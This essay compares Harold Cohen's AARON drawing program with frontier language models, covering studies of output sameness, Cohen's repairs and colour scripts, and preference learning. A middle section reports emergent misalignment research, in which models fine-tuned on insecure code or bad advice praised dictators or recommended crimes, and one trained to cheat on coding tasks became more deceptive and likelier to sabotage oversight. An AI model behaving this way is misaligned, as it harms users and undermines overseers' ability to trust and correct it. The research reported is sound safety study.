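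All of those models are now old. Tapan Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) covered 105 models released over five years, including several from 2026. He asked each model 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. He required one-word replies, which let him count exact matches without using embeddings or a model to judge the answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The census is very clear evidence that models tend to converge on the same answers, but it is limited evidence about longer work such as stories.

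### Comparing models with people

Parikh compared the models' answers with existing records of people naming members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. In the NoveltyBench study, eight of the authors answered 100 of the prompts themselves. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers that the paper prints.

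*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, written from the same 44 prompts from an online forum for amateur short fiction. Thennal and Hatzel took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. For most models, a story from the same model as the reference was chosen between 80% and 90% of the time. A human reference story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's, which was chosen only 30.8% of the time.

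An automatic method made most of these comparisons, but it matched human annotators' choices 82% of the time on a sample of 100. In that sample, when one model wrote the reference and the candidates came from another model and a person, the annotators chose the other model's story 91% of the time. This study is the strongest of those on open-ended writing because it compares whole narratives and includes human work on the same prompts.

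It matters whether we compare a model with one person or with a crowd. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep giving the same answer. AARON was more like one artist, as Cohen had expected. But a chatbot answers millions of people, so if the worry is that they will all get the same idea, we should compare it with a crowd. In these studies, the models usually give less varied answers than a crowd does.

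It is less clear whether the problem is growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, meaning that the answers' embeddings became more similar. On the 100 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model to each prompt and relied on embeddings, which can pick up length and formatting as well as ideas. In a pilot test, Parikh found that one model looked highly original by such a measure mainly because of its wordiness and layout. In his own census, he found no general trend across releases after allowing for the models' size and price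 class. Newer GPT and Gemini models gave more common answers, while Claude's fifth generation gave less common ones.

Changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied. When Zhang and colleagues left each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models of the day roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. A general instruction to be original helped much less. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery spread the embeddings out and made the most common idea less dominant, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. For stories, Thennal and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor making their word choices more random helped much.

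Repetition also makes selection less useful. The earlier arithmetic treated every picture as an independent attempt. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, produce at least one success 40% of the time. But GPT-4o's ten answers in the NoveltyBench study included only about three distinct ones. If equivalent answers succeed or fail together, ten attempts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the chance of at least one success drops to 14%. The same reduction applies to AARON's hundred overnight images, to whatever extent Cohen was right that he kept seeing the same generators in them.

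## How Cohen's judgements led to changes in the program

The sameness of AARON's pictures bored Cohen. He had to change the program's code to change what it could draw, because the same procedures had made all the pictures and he could not get rid of the sameness by choosing among them, however carefully.

Cohen changed AARON for two kinds of reason. Sometimes the program drew something plainly wrong, and he fixed the fault. At other times he had no complaint about the drawings but wanted a different kind of picture. Anyone hoping to copy his method needs to distinguish them, because people can find faults by inspecting a system's output, but even a complete list of faults may not suggest anything new for the system to do.

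### Repairing visible faults

The simplest case is the people who stood on each other's feet. Cohen printed an example from 1986 in his botanical garden paper. He traced the fault to the word "where" in AARON's main rule of composition, which was to put each thing where there was space. While AARON drew flat shapes, "where" could only mean a place on the paper. Once it drew people in a garden, "where" could also mean a place on the ground, and a figure that fitted on the paper might be standing on ground that another figure already occupied.

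Cohen kept the rule and added the floor plan, so that AARON checked each figure's position on the ground as well as on the page. He did not think it was enough for the program to arrange the figures in three dimensions and then work out how the scene looked, because a sensible arrangement in space can still make a poor picture. He pointed out that studio photographers took Polaroids while setting up a shot to see how the scene would look flat. In 1988 Cohen still considered his solution a crude version of how artists plan a picture.

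The noses took longer. According to Cohen's 1994 paper, AARON's people in the mid-1980s had noses made of a few marks inside the outline of the head, which showed which way it faced. By 1990, when the figures were three-dimensional, they had no facial features at all. Cohen attributed this to AARON's standard way of drawing a body, which gave every part its own closed outline. We don't see a line between a shoulder and an upper arm, or a border all the way round a nose. At the joints, he let the unwanted lines pass for the edges of clothing, which he called "a cheap fix". Clothing couldn't explain lines across a face, so he left the features out.

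Cohen solved the problem in 1991. AARON still built a closed outline for each part internally, but it now left some of that outline undrawn. Which piece it left out depended on the angle of view. If the program omitted a line that also formed the edge of the whole figure, the drawing would show a version of the original fault, such as a hole where the shoulder should be or a gap instead of a nose.

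To prevent this, Cohen had AARON build a slightly different core figure for each part of the body and each range of viewing angles. He found the work so tedious that he stopped after covering a fairly narrow range of roughly frontal views. He had fixed the fault partly by limiting what AARON drew, which a visitor could not have known from the finished pictures.

Cohen also dealt with some faults before they appeared in a painting. On a screen, AARON could colour a shape row by row, but the painting machine used brushes and wet dyes, so the colour could be uneven if one edge of a shape dried while the brush was working elsewhere. Foliage could also divide the visible part of a leaf into several patches that all needed the same colour. Cohen tried and abandoned several methods of filling these shapes, and a job he had expected to take two or three weeks took most of a year. He judged the results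 from an on-screen simulation, before the machine had painted any figures.

### From abstract shapes to people

Cohen gave two reasons for the change he made in 1980, which eventually led AARON from abstract drawings to people. In the 1988 paper, he said he had always wanted to widen the range of the program's output. In 1994 he added that he had run out of ideas. He had expected to keep giving AARON basic abilities, like telling a closed form from an open one, but he had begun to suspect that the human mind uses only a few, and he wasn't finding any more.

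Cohen looked for help in how young children scribble. Around the time children begin to treat their marks as standing for things, their round-and-round line moves outward and encloses the rest of the scribble. He never managed to simulate this behaviour, but it gave him the idea of building a core figure and drawing an outline around it.

While he was working on this, a colleague asked whether AARON could draw an animal. Cohen had never drawn animals and doubted that it could. He gave the program a simple stick figure to enclose, and the results looked startlingly like the rock drawings of the African Bushmen. When he added information about the body's bulk, they looked more like the cave paintings of northern Europe.

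Cohen soon dropped the animals but kept the new method, and AARON's abstract shapes now looked like solid objects. They seemed to him to need a space to exist in, so he let them overlap. By about 1984 he felt he could no longer avoid telling the program something about the real world, and in 1985 it began drawing people, which he had not planned. He wrote that following a system's own logic can override "the private inclinations of the investigator".

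Museum visitors had responded to the abstract drawings as images, as Cohen wanted. But he changed direction, partly because the new shapes in AARON's output suggested a possibility he had not been looking for.

### Why Cohen wanted AARON to use colour

Cohen set out to make AARON colour its drawings because he was unhappy with the division of labour, not with the coloured drawings themselves. By 1986 it seemed inappropriate to him that a program clever enough to produce endless drawings could not colour them. In the Orcas Center talk, he recalled wondering whether AARON was working for him or he was working for AARON.

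Cohen also changed the drawings because he wanted colour. He thought he would have a better chance with a simpler picture, such as a portrait of a head and torso. But AARON's outlines would look too blunt at that size, and the program could not place an arm across a body. He therefore gave the figures their three-dimensional structure, and the noses disappeared during this work.

Cohen said that the existing drawings served their purpose well enough, and that he had regarded their flat figures as "simply a mode" and not a limitation. The bluntness of the line became a fault only when he imagined using it for portraits. A list of faults drawn up before 1986 would probably not have mentioned the bluntness, because whether a drawing is satisfactory can depend on what its maker wants to do next.

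### Cohen's claim that nothing had been wrong

In 2001 Cohen claimed that no change in AARON's direction had ever come from anything wrong with the program's output. This goes against an appealing picture of his career, in which he found faults in the drawings each morning and gradually corrected the program until it was good.

Cohen's moves to figures and to colour support the claim. His changes to the feet and noses do not refute it, because he was repairing a kind of picture he had already decided to make. The three-dimensional figures are a harder case, because he did identify weaknesses in the drawings, but only after he had decided on colour.

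Cohen's remarks in 2010 fit this division too. He said he had worked on the program almost daily for more than twenty years, making "small shifts in response to the program's output". He made large changes after generally reviewing where he and AARON had got to. Steady correction therefore describes much of his daily work, but it does not explain how AARON came to draw people or choose colours.

The output did have some influence on the large changes. Sundararajan (2013), in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity*, quotes an email in which Cohen said that AARON's results followed a bell curve. Most were roughly what he expected, and the outliers were those he had not anticipated. He looked to the outliers for clues about how to move forward, and often selected the ones that pointed the way he wanted to go.

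He added that this required a large output. If the curve were a normal distribution, only about one image in 370 would lie more than three standard deviations from his expectations, so at a hundred images a night he would wait almost four nights for one. The curve here measures surprise rather than quality. Cohen could treat such an image as a suggestion, whereas someone trying to make a program more reliable might treat it as an error and change the code to prevent it.

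Two later episodes are harder to reconcile with the claim. In 2009 Cohen rewrote how AARON generated forms because the old generators bored him, and it seems fair to call their repetition something wrong with the output.

His return to painting in 2010 began even more clearly with a dislike. He had printed some small panels for a sculpture commission he did not win, with neutral grey backgrounds that he "didn't like at all". One day, with nothing better to do, he painted over the backgrounds in oils and could hardly believe the difference.

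Both episodes came after 2001, so the claim may have been true when Cohen made it, but it doesn't cover his whole career. In 2010 he also began by changing what he did with AARON's images rather than the code. His account of his motives calls for some caution, since he warned in the same talk that things can always sound "rational and purposeful after the event".

### Colour by rules

Cohen at first assumed that a program would have to colour a picture as an expert painter does, by putting down a colour, looking at it, adjusting it and carrying on until the whole picture seems right. AARON could not work like that because it could not see. In *The Art of Self-Assembly*, Cohen said that he lost two frustrating years to this assumption. He then realised that AARON's strengths were the opposite of a painter's. People find it very hard to hold a complicated colour scheme in their heads, but a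 program can store one exactly, provided that someone can tell it how to organise the scheme.

Colour theory gave Cohen little help with that, because it covered how to measure and describe colours but hardly touched on how to use them. The painter Josef Albers had written about how colours affect one another, but Cohen thought the findings were too closely tied to a single kind of image. An apple green that works in one of Albers's square bands produces a different response on a face.

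According to his 1994 paper, in the second half of 1992 Cohen started from a principle he had taught his painting students for years, that a colour's brightness (how light or dark it is) matters more than its hue (its position on the spectrum). He reasoned that the eye mainly detects brightness. His first rules therefore controlled brightness and left hue more or less to chance, and by the end of the year they were producing respectable colour on the screen.

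AARON could not control brightness just by giving similar colours similar numbers. Its rules specified each colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, which is how a screen produces it, but our eyes are much more sensitive to green than to blue. On a modern screen, pure green at full strength measures about ten times as bright as pure blue.

Cohen next replaced the random hues with what he called colour chords. A colour space is a three-dimensional arrangement in which similar colours lie close together. To make a chord, AARON picked several colours with a particular spatial relationship, much as a musical chord combines notes a set distance apart. Every colour in the chord also had to stay reasonably vivid as the program made it lighter or darker.

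By the following summer, Cohen was basing his own paintings on AARON's colours. His assistant enlarged the pictures onto canvas from slides of the screen. Cohen stayed close to the program's colours in some paintings and changed them a good deal in others, though he admitted the changes didn't necessarily improve the paintings.

### How the colour rules became unmanageable

As Cohen added to these rules, they grew into a long list of situations, each paired with a response. AARON went down the list until it found a situation that matched the current state of the picture, then carried out the response. Each rule affected all the rules below it, because AARON reached those only when no earlier rule matched.

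An invented example shows how this causes trouble. Suppose a program chooses the tone of a leaf with three rules, and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the background is dark, make the leaf medium.
2. If the leaf touches a light-coloured face, make it dark.
3. Otherwise, make it medium.

The programmer notices that some leaves disappear because they and the background are both of medium brightness. The obvious repair is to add a rule, at the top of the list, that makes the leaf light if the background is medium.

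| Leaf's surroundings | Tone before the repair | Tone after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark background | Medium | Medium |
| Light background, no face | Medium | Medium |
| Medium background, no face | Medium, so the leaf disappears | Light |
| Medium background, touching a light face | Dark | Light, so the leaf merges with the face |

The new rule fixes the fault that the programmer saw but creates another in pictures that used to be fine. Putting it below the rule about faces would avoid the problem, but only a programmer who thought of faces while fixing backgrounds would know to do that. Nobody can check every case in a longer list, because ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways and twenty in more than a million.

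AARON's colour rules had the same kind of problem. In 2010 Cohen recalled that a change in one place could easily spoil something elsewhere, "and frequently did". The abstract of *AARON, Colorist*, a 2006 Computer Arts Society talk, also says that new rules often broke code buried deep in the program. It says AARON had built up its expertise in colour over twenty years, but going by the 1994 paper, the colour rules were about 14 years old by then.

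Eventually, Cohen could not develop the system any further. To force himself to see the problem differently, he began rewriting the rules in terms of hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is) instead of red, green and blue. Before he had got far, he replaced all the rules with a few lines of code that chose colours partly by chance.

Cohen abandoned the system because he could no longer improve it safely. He did not say that its pictures had got worse, and the abstract calls it "highly successful". Someone who judged AARON only by its output would have had no reason to expect him to give it up, because the pictures could stay good while the code was becoming impossible to revise.

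Cohen could not always find the code responsible for what he saw, even when he could read every line of the program. Viewers often said that AARON had a personality. In a 1979 passage quoted by Right Click Save, Cohen wrote that he knew of nothing in the program to account for this personality and would not know how to give AARON a different one. By 1988 he thought AARON's style came from so many interacting decisions that it made no sense to ask how much each one contributed.

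### When there are no rules to edit

Most of a frontier model's behaviour is like AARON's personality in that a developer can't alter it by changing a line of code. The behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Developers usually revise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers or on people's preferences between answers. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, and the model uses the same weights for other tasks.

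In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

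The researchers used a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning freedom from harmful intent, and separately for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded plain nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the problem spread, though neither shows how the model would behave in everyday use.

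Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as teaching material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the person giving the answer, as well as on the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect well beyond programming. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, but not when fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a person checking the training data would be more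 likely to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Their grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and the models became broadly misaligned without having any bad answers to copy.

These experimenters deliberately trained their models on bad behaviour, whereas a developer making an ordinary repair is trying to improve behaviour. The results were also weaker in more realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The research shows that a narrow change can affect a model's behaviour widely, but not how often ordinary repairs do this.

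### Why a narrow change spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model adopts. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, from its original training text. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or careless character than of a competent assistant, so training on it may push the model towards that character, who also has unpleasant opinions about other things.

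To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. From about 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called one of these the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

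Nadaf found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, contained a similar structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and measured how its internal activity differed. When he blocked that pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

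This is strong evidence that the persona matters in that model, but the method would be a poor repair because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code, the educational versions gave 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, against 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure ones. The answers of this smaller model did not show the contrast that made the original result interesting.

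Other researchers have complicated the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features in four models to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did, so the form of the training examples seems to matter as well as their subject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model shifts from one character to another and that its representation of characters in general also breaks down.

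The damage is also much worse on some questions than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, developers may be able to predict some side effects of a revision before they make it.

### Undoing the damage

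Cohen had to find each broken colour rule in AARON himself. He had no equivalent of the easy remedy that sometimes works for emergent misalignment, which is to fine-tune the model on harmless examples. When Wang and colleagues did this to a model they had trained on insecure code, the misaligned answers stopped after 200 examples.

But good answers do not prove that the underlying tendency has gone. Nadaf tried three ways of directly editing the weights of a misaligned model, which is the closest thing to correcting a faulty rule, and the tendency remained each time. In one case, the model rebuilt almost all of the pattern that the edit was meant to remove. Wang and colleagues retrained their model instead of editing its weights, so their result does not conflict with Nadaf's. Together, the two results leave open whether retraining removes a tendency or only stops it from showing.

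Side effects are also harder to notice in a language model than they were in AARON. When Cohen changed a colour rule, the damage appeared in the colours of the next pictures, which he was already checking. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code and then tests only its code could miss the misalignment. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring internal features, such as the toxic persona, as an early warning. In some of their experiments, that feature became more active before the model's answers to their test questions showed any misalignment.

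## Colour and form rules whose results Cohen could not predict

One morning in 2006, soon after he had started to rewrite AARON's long list of colour rules, Cohen woke with a plan for replacing them that seemed too simple to work. He wrote the code anyway, in half an hour by his own account or twenty minutes according to Franz Inc. The program was soon producing images that he considered as good as any the rules had made, and much more varied. Although he had written the new method himself, he could not tell from the code what a picture would look like.

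### How a script chose the colours

The method treats a colour as a combination of hue, lightness and saturation. In his 2009 talk, Cohen explained how AARON chose the lightness and saturation:

1. AARON picks three random numbers in a high range, three in a middle range and three in a low range. These nine numbers supply every lightness and every saturation in the picture. The original version used seven numbers in each range.
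2. AARON generates a script, which is a short list of two-letter codes. The first letter gives the range for lightness and the second gives the range for saturation, so HL means high lightness with low saturation. Three ranges make nine possible codes.
3. AARON gives each code in the script a percentage, which sets how often it will use that code when it makes a new colour.

Cohen's example was a script with three codes. If AARON used it to make 50 colours, they would divide like this on average:

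| Code | Percentage | Lightness | Saturation | Expected number of colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM | 70% | High | Medium | 35 |
| ML | 20% | Medium | Low | 10 |
| HH | 10% | High | High | 5 |

The actual numbers vary because AARON picks each colour at random. The number of HM colours would fall between 29 and 41 about 95% of the time. Each code also allows nine pairings of lightness and saturation, so this script allows 27 pairings before the program chooses any hues.

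A separate procedure handled hue. In the earliest versions, all the leaves on a tree had the same hue and differed only in lightness and saturation. By 2009, AARON chose hues more for their relation to the background and to one another.

A reader can tell from the example, without running it, that about 40 of the 50 colours will be light, none will be dark and about five will be very vivid. But the script controls only how many colours of each type AARON makes, not where they go or how much of the picture they cover. If AARON colours 50 shapes and one of them fills half the canvas, that shape has a 70% chance of being moderately vivid, a 20% chance of being dull and a 10% chance of being very vivid. The same script could therefore produce three very different pictures.

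In three years of using the method, Cohen never got much beyond this sort of rough forecast. He could not read a script and predict what it would do, as a musician might read a score and hear the melody. He could not write a script to get an effect he wanted, and he could change an existing one only in the most general way. He had to look up his own code before he could describe it in a talk.

According to the abstract of his 2006 talk to the Computer Arts Society, however, the program had "a high level of control" over the kind of colouring it did. Both accounts can be true. Cohen couldn't have designed such a script beforehand, but once he had run it and seen the results, he could use it again and expect the same kind of colouring.

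### Usable colour and useful colour

The nine numbers, the codes and the percentages were all random, yet most of the colour schemes were usable. Cohen asked why, with random values, anyone would expect a usable scheme except by accident. One script produced delicate, silvery greys unlike anything he might have done as a painter, and another produced an almost completely black image.

Very few of the schemes were useful to Cohen, though. A scheme was usable if it worked as colour, and other skilled colourists might well have accepted it. To be useful, it had to be vivid and interesting enough for the pictures he wanted to make. A nearly black picture could work as colour and still not help him. Cohen stopped AARON from generating a new script for each run and kept a handful that consistently gave him results he liked.

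Keeping a script was a bigger commitment for Cohen than picking a print in the morning, because the script would also colour pictures he had not yet seen. A few good pictures were weak evidence that it would keep working. A script that pleased him half the time would do so five times in a row about once in 32 attempts. If he had tested 100 such scripts on five pictures each, about three would have looked reliable. Cohen did not say how many scripts he tested or how many pictures he looked at, but years of further use would have revealed any script that had done well only by chance.

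Cohen is unlikely to have tried every possible script. If the percentages went up in steps of ten, the nine codes would allow 43,758 different scripts. At a hundred images a night, AARON would have needed more than 14 months to make one picture with each. Many of these scripts would have given similar results, but he could not have known from reading them which ones were worth trying.

Cohen considered two explanations for the method's success. He might have stumbled on an unlikely strategy that worked, or the code might contain the knowledge of colour he had built up over half a lifetime. He favoured the second, though he had no idea how that knowledge had ended up in a few lines written in half an hour. He was also sure that no human colourist could work as the program did.

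The method's design gives his view some support. It controls lightness directly, which fits the principle he had taught his painting students for years. It also limits each picture to nine values, and their repetition probably helps unify the colours. A better test would be to colour the same drawings with completely random colours and ask people to rate both sets without knowing which was which. Cohen described no such test in his talks. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the method and how much from his choice of scripts.

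### Shapes that assembled themselves

By early 2009 AARON could handle colour without Cohen, but he still had to write separate code for each family of forms. He thought viewers stop paying attention to the colour of a shape once they recognise it as a picture of something, so he wanted shapes that suggested leaves or flowers without depicting any particular kind. He spent many hours writing procedures to produce these shapes, and had to write more of them when he moved AARON's scenes from forests and meadows to something like an underwater reef.

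That summer he began a version in which AARON built forms out of triangular cells. Each new cell attached its narrow end to an existing cell, either at one of that cell's other two corners or midway between them. In his first sketch, Cohen required only that the point of attachment fall within the body of an existing cell. Once enough cells had joined, AARON traced the outer boundary of the mass and drew it with essentially the same freehand line that Cohen had developed for the program nearly forty years earlier.

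In his 2010 Orcas Center talk, Cohen described the cells as hexagonal. He may have changed their shape in the intervening year, but he did not mention doing so.

Cohen got different kinds of forms by changing the rules for attaching a cell:

| Rule for attaching a new cell | Forms it produced |
|---|---|
| Attach to any existing cell | A wide variety of abstract shapes |
| Attach only to the newest cell | Meandering tendrils |
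| Attach to the newest cell, but periodically go back to an earlier one and continue from there | Plant-like shapes |
| Follow the plant rule with cells that are wider for their length | Cactus-like shapes |

These rules are local, dealing only with how one cell joins another. The rule for tendrils doesn't describe a tendril, but it produces one because a chain of cells that grows only from its tip has to wander. With three sites to choose from at each step, a chain of 20 cells can take 3^19 routes, or more than a billion. Many would look alike, but someone reading the rule could hardly picture them all.

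AARON also combined simple forms into more complex ones and arranged them in colonies. It placed each new form in an area that already contained others of its kind. When that colony could support no more, AARON started another in the least populated part of the picture. Cohen had not intended the new method to deal with composition, but he thought the results were comparable to anything AARON had composed before.

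Cohen found that the cells produced usable forms only when he concentrated on the attachment rules and ignored what the result might look like. When he tried to devise rules for something he thought he might like, such as an octopus or a fish, the results were "uniformly hopeless". He had little or no control over a form's appearance, and he "either liked it and used it" or abandoned it.

This is a stronger claim than Cohen made in 2009, about six weeks into the work, when he said that some of the forms would have to suggest real things and that more specialised rules had achieved this. He also knew that widening the cells turned slender plants into something like cacti, so he had a rough idea of what some changes would do, at least after seeing them once. He could change an existing form in a general direction, but he could not start with an octopus and work out the rules for making one.

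### Judging the program by its results

When AARON's people stood on each other's feet, Cohen knew which rule was responsible and could work out a repair. He could not do this with the colour scripts and cell rules, even though he had written the program. He had to run it, look at what it made, and decide whether to keep the script or rule that had produced the result.

Because Cohen could not predict the results of these rules, his position was closer to that of a frontier model's developer than it had been when he wrote rules for noses and elbows. The developer chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward, but has to run the trained model to find out how it behaves. Some tendencies become obvious only after the model has produced many answers.

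OpenAI's models developed such a habit beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the problem did not show up in falling test scores or unusual training measurements. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and the habit became hard to miss only as it grew over several generations of models. OpenAI traced it to the "Nerdy" option in the chatbot's personality feature, and explained that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to instruct its newest model to mention the creatures less often.

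Cohen could not have told AARON in words to use fewer silvery greys, but he had an advantage that OpenAI lacked, because his code was short enough for him to read all of it. By reading it, he could work out what the program could never do, though not what a picture would look like. The example script can never make a dark colour, because none of its codes takes lightness from the low range. Nobody can read through a frontier model's billions of weights and establish in the same way that it will never mention a goblin.

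Because the code was short, Cohen could also change one percentage, leave everything else alone and have a new batch of pictures by morning. A developer testing how one change in the training data affects a frontier model may have to pay for another long training run, and often cannot afford to test each change separately.

Cohen and the developers of frontier models also have different aims. Cohen could accept whatever the cells produced because nobody had asked him for a particular image, whereas people ask a frontier model for particular things, and its developer can't discard every request that the model handles badly. Cohen found that the cells worked best when he stopped aiming at a result, but that approach would suit little of AI development. It may have some use where the purpose is to collect unexpected ideas and a person will sort through them afterwards.

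AARON's colour method shows that simple, readable code can still produce results that are hard to predict. Cohen knew the program better than anyone and had decades of experience with colour, but he still had to look at the pictures to see how the colours had turned out. Even if researchers could one day read a frontier model's weights as easily as Cohen read his scripts, they might still have to judge its open-ended work by looking at the output.

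### When the program no longer needed him

Cohen had spent half his life trying to make AARON intelligent enough to work without him, but the 2009 version worked on its own with no apparent intelligence. He admitted that this "sudden apparent irrelevance of intelligence" troubled him deeply. In an interview published in Sundararajan and Brown's *Collaborations with My Other Self* (2011), the catalogue for his San Diego exhibition, he recalled feeling that the program no longer needed him, which was almost like facing a divorce.

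Having to judge AARON differently may have contributed to Cohen's sense that their dialogue had ended. Under the old rules, a disappointing picture could give him something to fix. With the scripts and cells, he could accept or reject a result, but he did not learn from rejecting it how to get a better one.

Cohen's return to painting by hand in 2010 began with the small panels whose grey backgrounds he had painted over. He then did the same to pictures he had prepared for a London show, and was soon painting over the entire image. He changed AARON to produce an underpainting, an unfinished image for him to continue. By 2011 the program was printing only the outlines of a drawing and making a separate colour sketch to guide him. Cohen preferred this because oil paint looks best when light reflects from the white ground beneath it, and he felt that painting over an underpainting lost some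 clarity.

Cohen only later worked out why the painted backgrounds had made such a difference. He had been simplifying AARON's pictures, which left larger, flatter areas of colour. A printer gives every dot the same emphasis, so these areas showed no sign that anybody had made them. He thought this made it harder for viewers to believe the picture was intentional. More complicated images had avoided this problem because viewers found the intention in the subject.

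Cohen adjusted colours and emphasis and clarified passages that were hard to read, which let him respond to one part of a picture without having to accept or reject the whole. He did not add forms of his own to AARON's drawings, partly because he found the program's "handwriting" too difficult to imitate. He also began moving between his studio and his computer again, changing the program to suit the painting. The paintings from these years are much weaker evidence of what AARON could do alone than of what it could do with Cohen.

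Cohen later began leaving parts of the canvas bare, and Sundararajan reports that he did this in all his paintings from 2013 on. He used patches of colour to show viewers which of AARON's marks belonged together, and compared this to naming constellations in randomly scattered stars.

In 2015, when he was finding it harder to get around, Cohen started colouring the drawings with his finger on a seven-foot touch screen. Cohen (2016), in *Fingerpainting for the 21st Century*, explained that he mixed his colours in numbered "pots" and the program recorded which pot he had used for each stroke. If he changed the colour in a pot, every stroke made with it changed too, so he could alter the colour relationships across a whole painting without painting over anything. The printer could not reproduce some of the colours on the screen, so he adjusted them by hand until the print had the same effect.

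AARON still produced far more than Cohen could use. When Sundararajan visited the studio in January 2016, three months before Cohen's death, he told her that most of the program's drawings remained uncoloured because he could not figure out how to colour them. She took notes during the visit, which Cohen later approved.

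## Whether a program can learn its maker's judgement

Cohen never found a way for AARON to judge its own pictures, and he explained the difficulty in several talks between 1999 and 2010. Since then, AI developers have built systems that learn to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer. These systems overcome several of the obstacles Cohen described, but not the one he thought mattered most.

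### Why AARON could not assess its own pictures

AARON could record the numbers behind a picture, but in a 2006 talk quoted by Right Click Save, Cohen said these numbers did not usefully describe the image. He thought he might have to devise a way to describe what he saw in terms AARON could use, then work out which combinations of values went with the pictures he liked. He wondered whether that was possible.

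The machine learning Cohen knew about could not learn his judgement, because a person first had to choose which features of each example the program would learn from. For a garden scene, these might be the number of figures and the share of the page they cover. Cohen could not name features that would account for his verdicts.

AARON also had no memory of its earlier work. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, whom Sundararajan quotes, said it had no sense of experience from one drawing to the next. Cohen could have stored the drawings, but AARON could have learned little from them without a record of what was good or bad about each one, and Cohen had no scheme for recording that.

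Even if AARON could have detected that a picture was bad, it could not have identified what to change. Each picture resulted from thousands of decisions about position, line and colour, and any of them might have been at fault. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

Cohen could not always have explained his verdicts either. In a 2013 email to Sundararajan, he wrote that much of the time he didn't bother to put into words why he preferred one image to another, just as he might not bother to explain why he preferred one Cézanne to another. He sometimes chose an image because it was an outstandingly clear example of what he thought he was doing, or of the exact opposite. At the time, he was picking drawings to paint from and was still unsure what to look for in them. Selection had become "part of the creative process, not a posthoc critical function".

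Cohen's deepest doubt, which he raised in 2001, was whether a program could ever contain enough of the chain of criteria behind his standards to develop as an artist does. For example, he might reject a leaf because its colour was too close to the background. He cared about that because he wanted colour, rather than the subject, to organise the picture, and he wanted that because of a lifetime spent as a painter. A program could learn to reject the leaf without having any of Cohen's reasons for caring about its colour.

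### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning avoids asking people for their reasons. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one, and a program learns from many such choices. Most versions use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

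P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose one garden scene has a score of 3 and another has a score of 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the judge should choose the first scene 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

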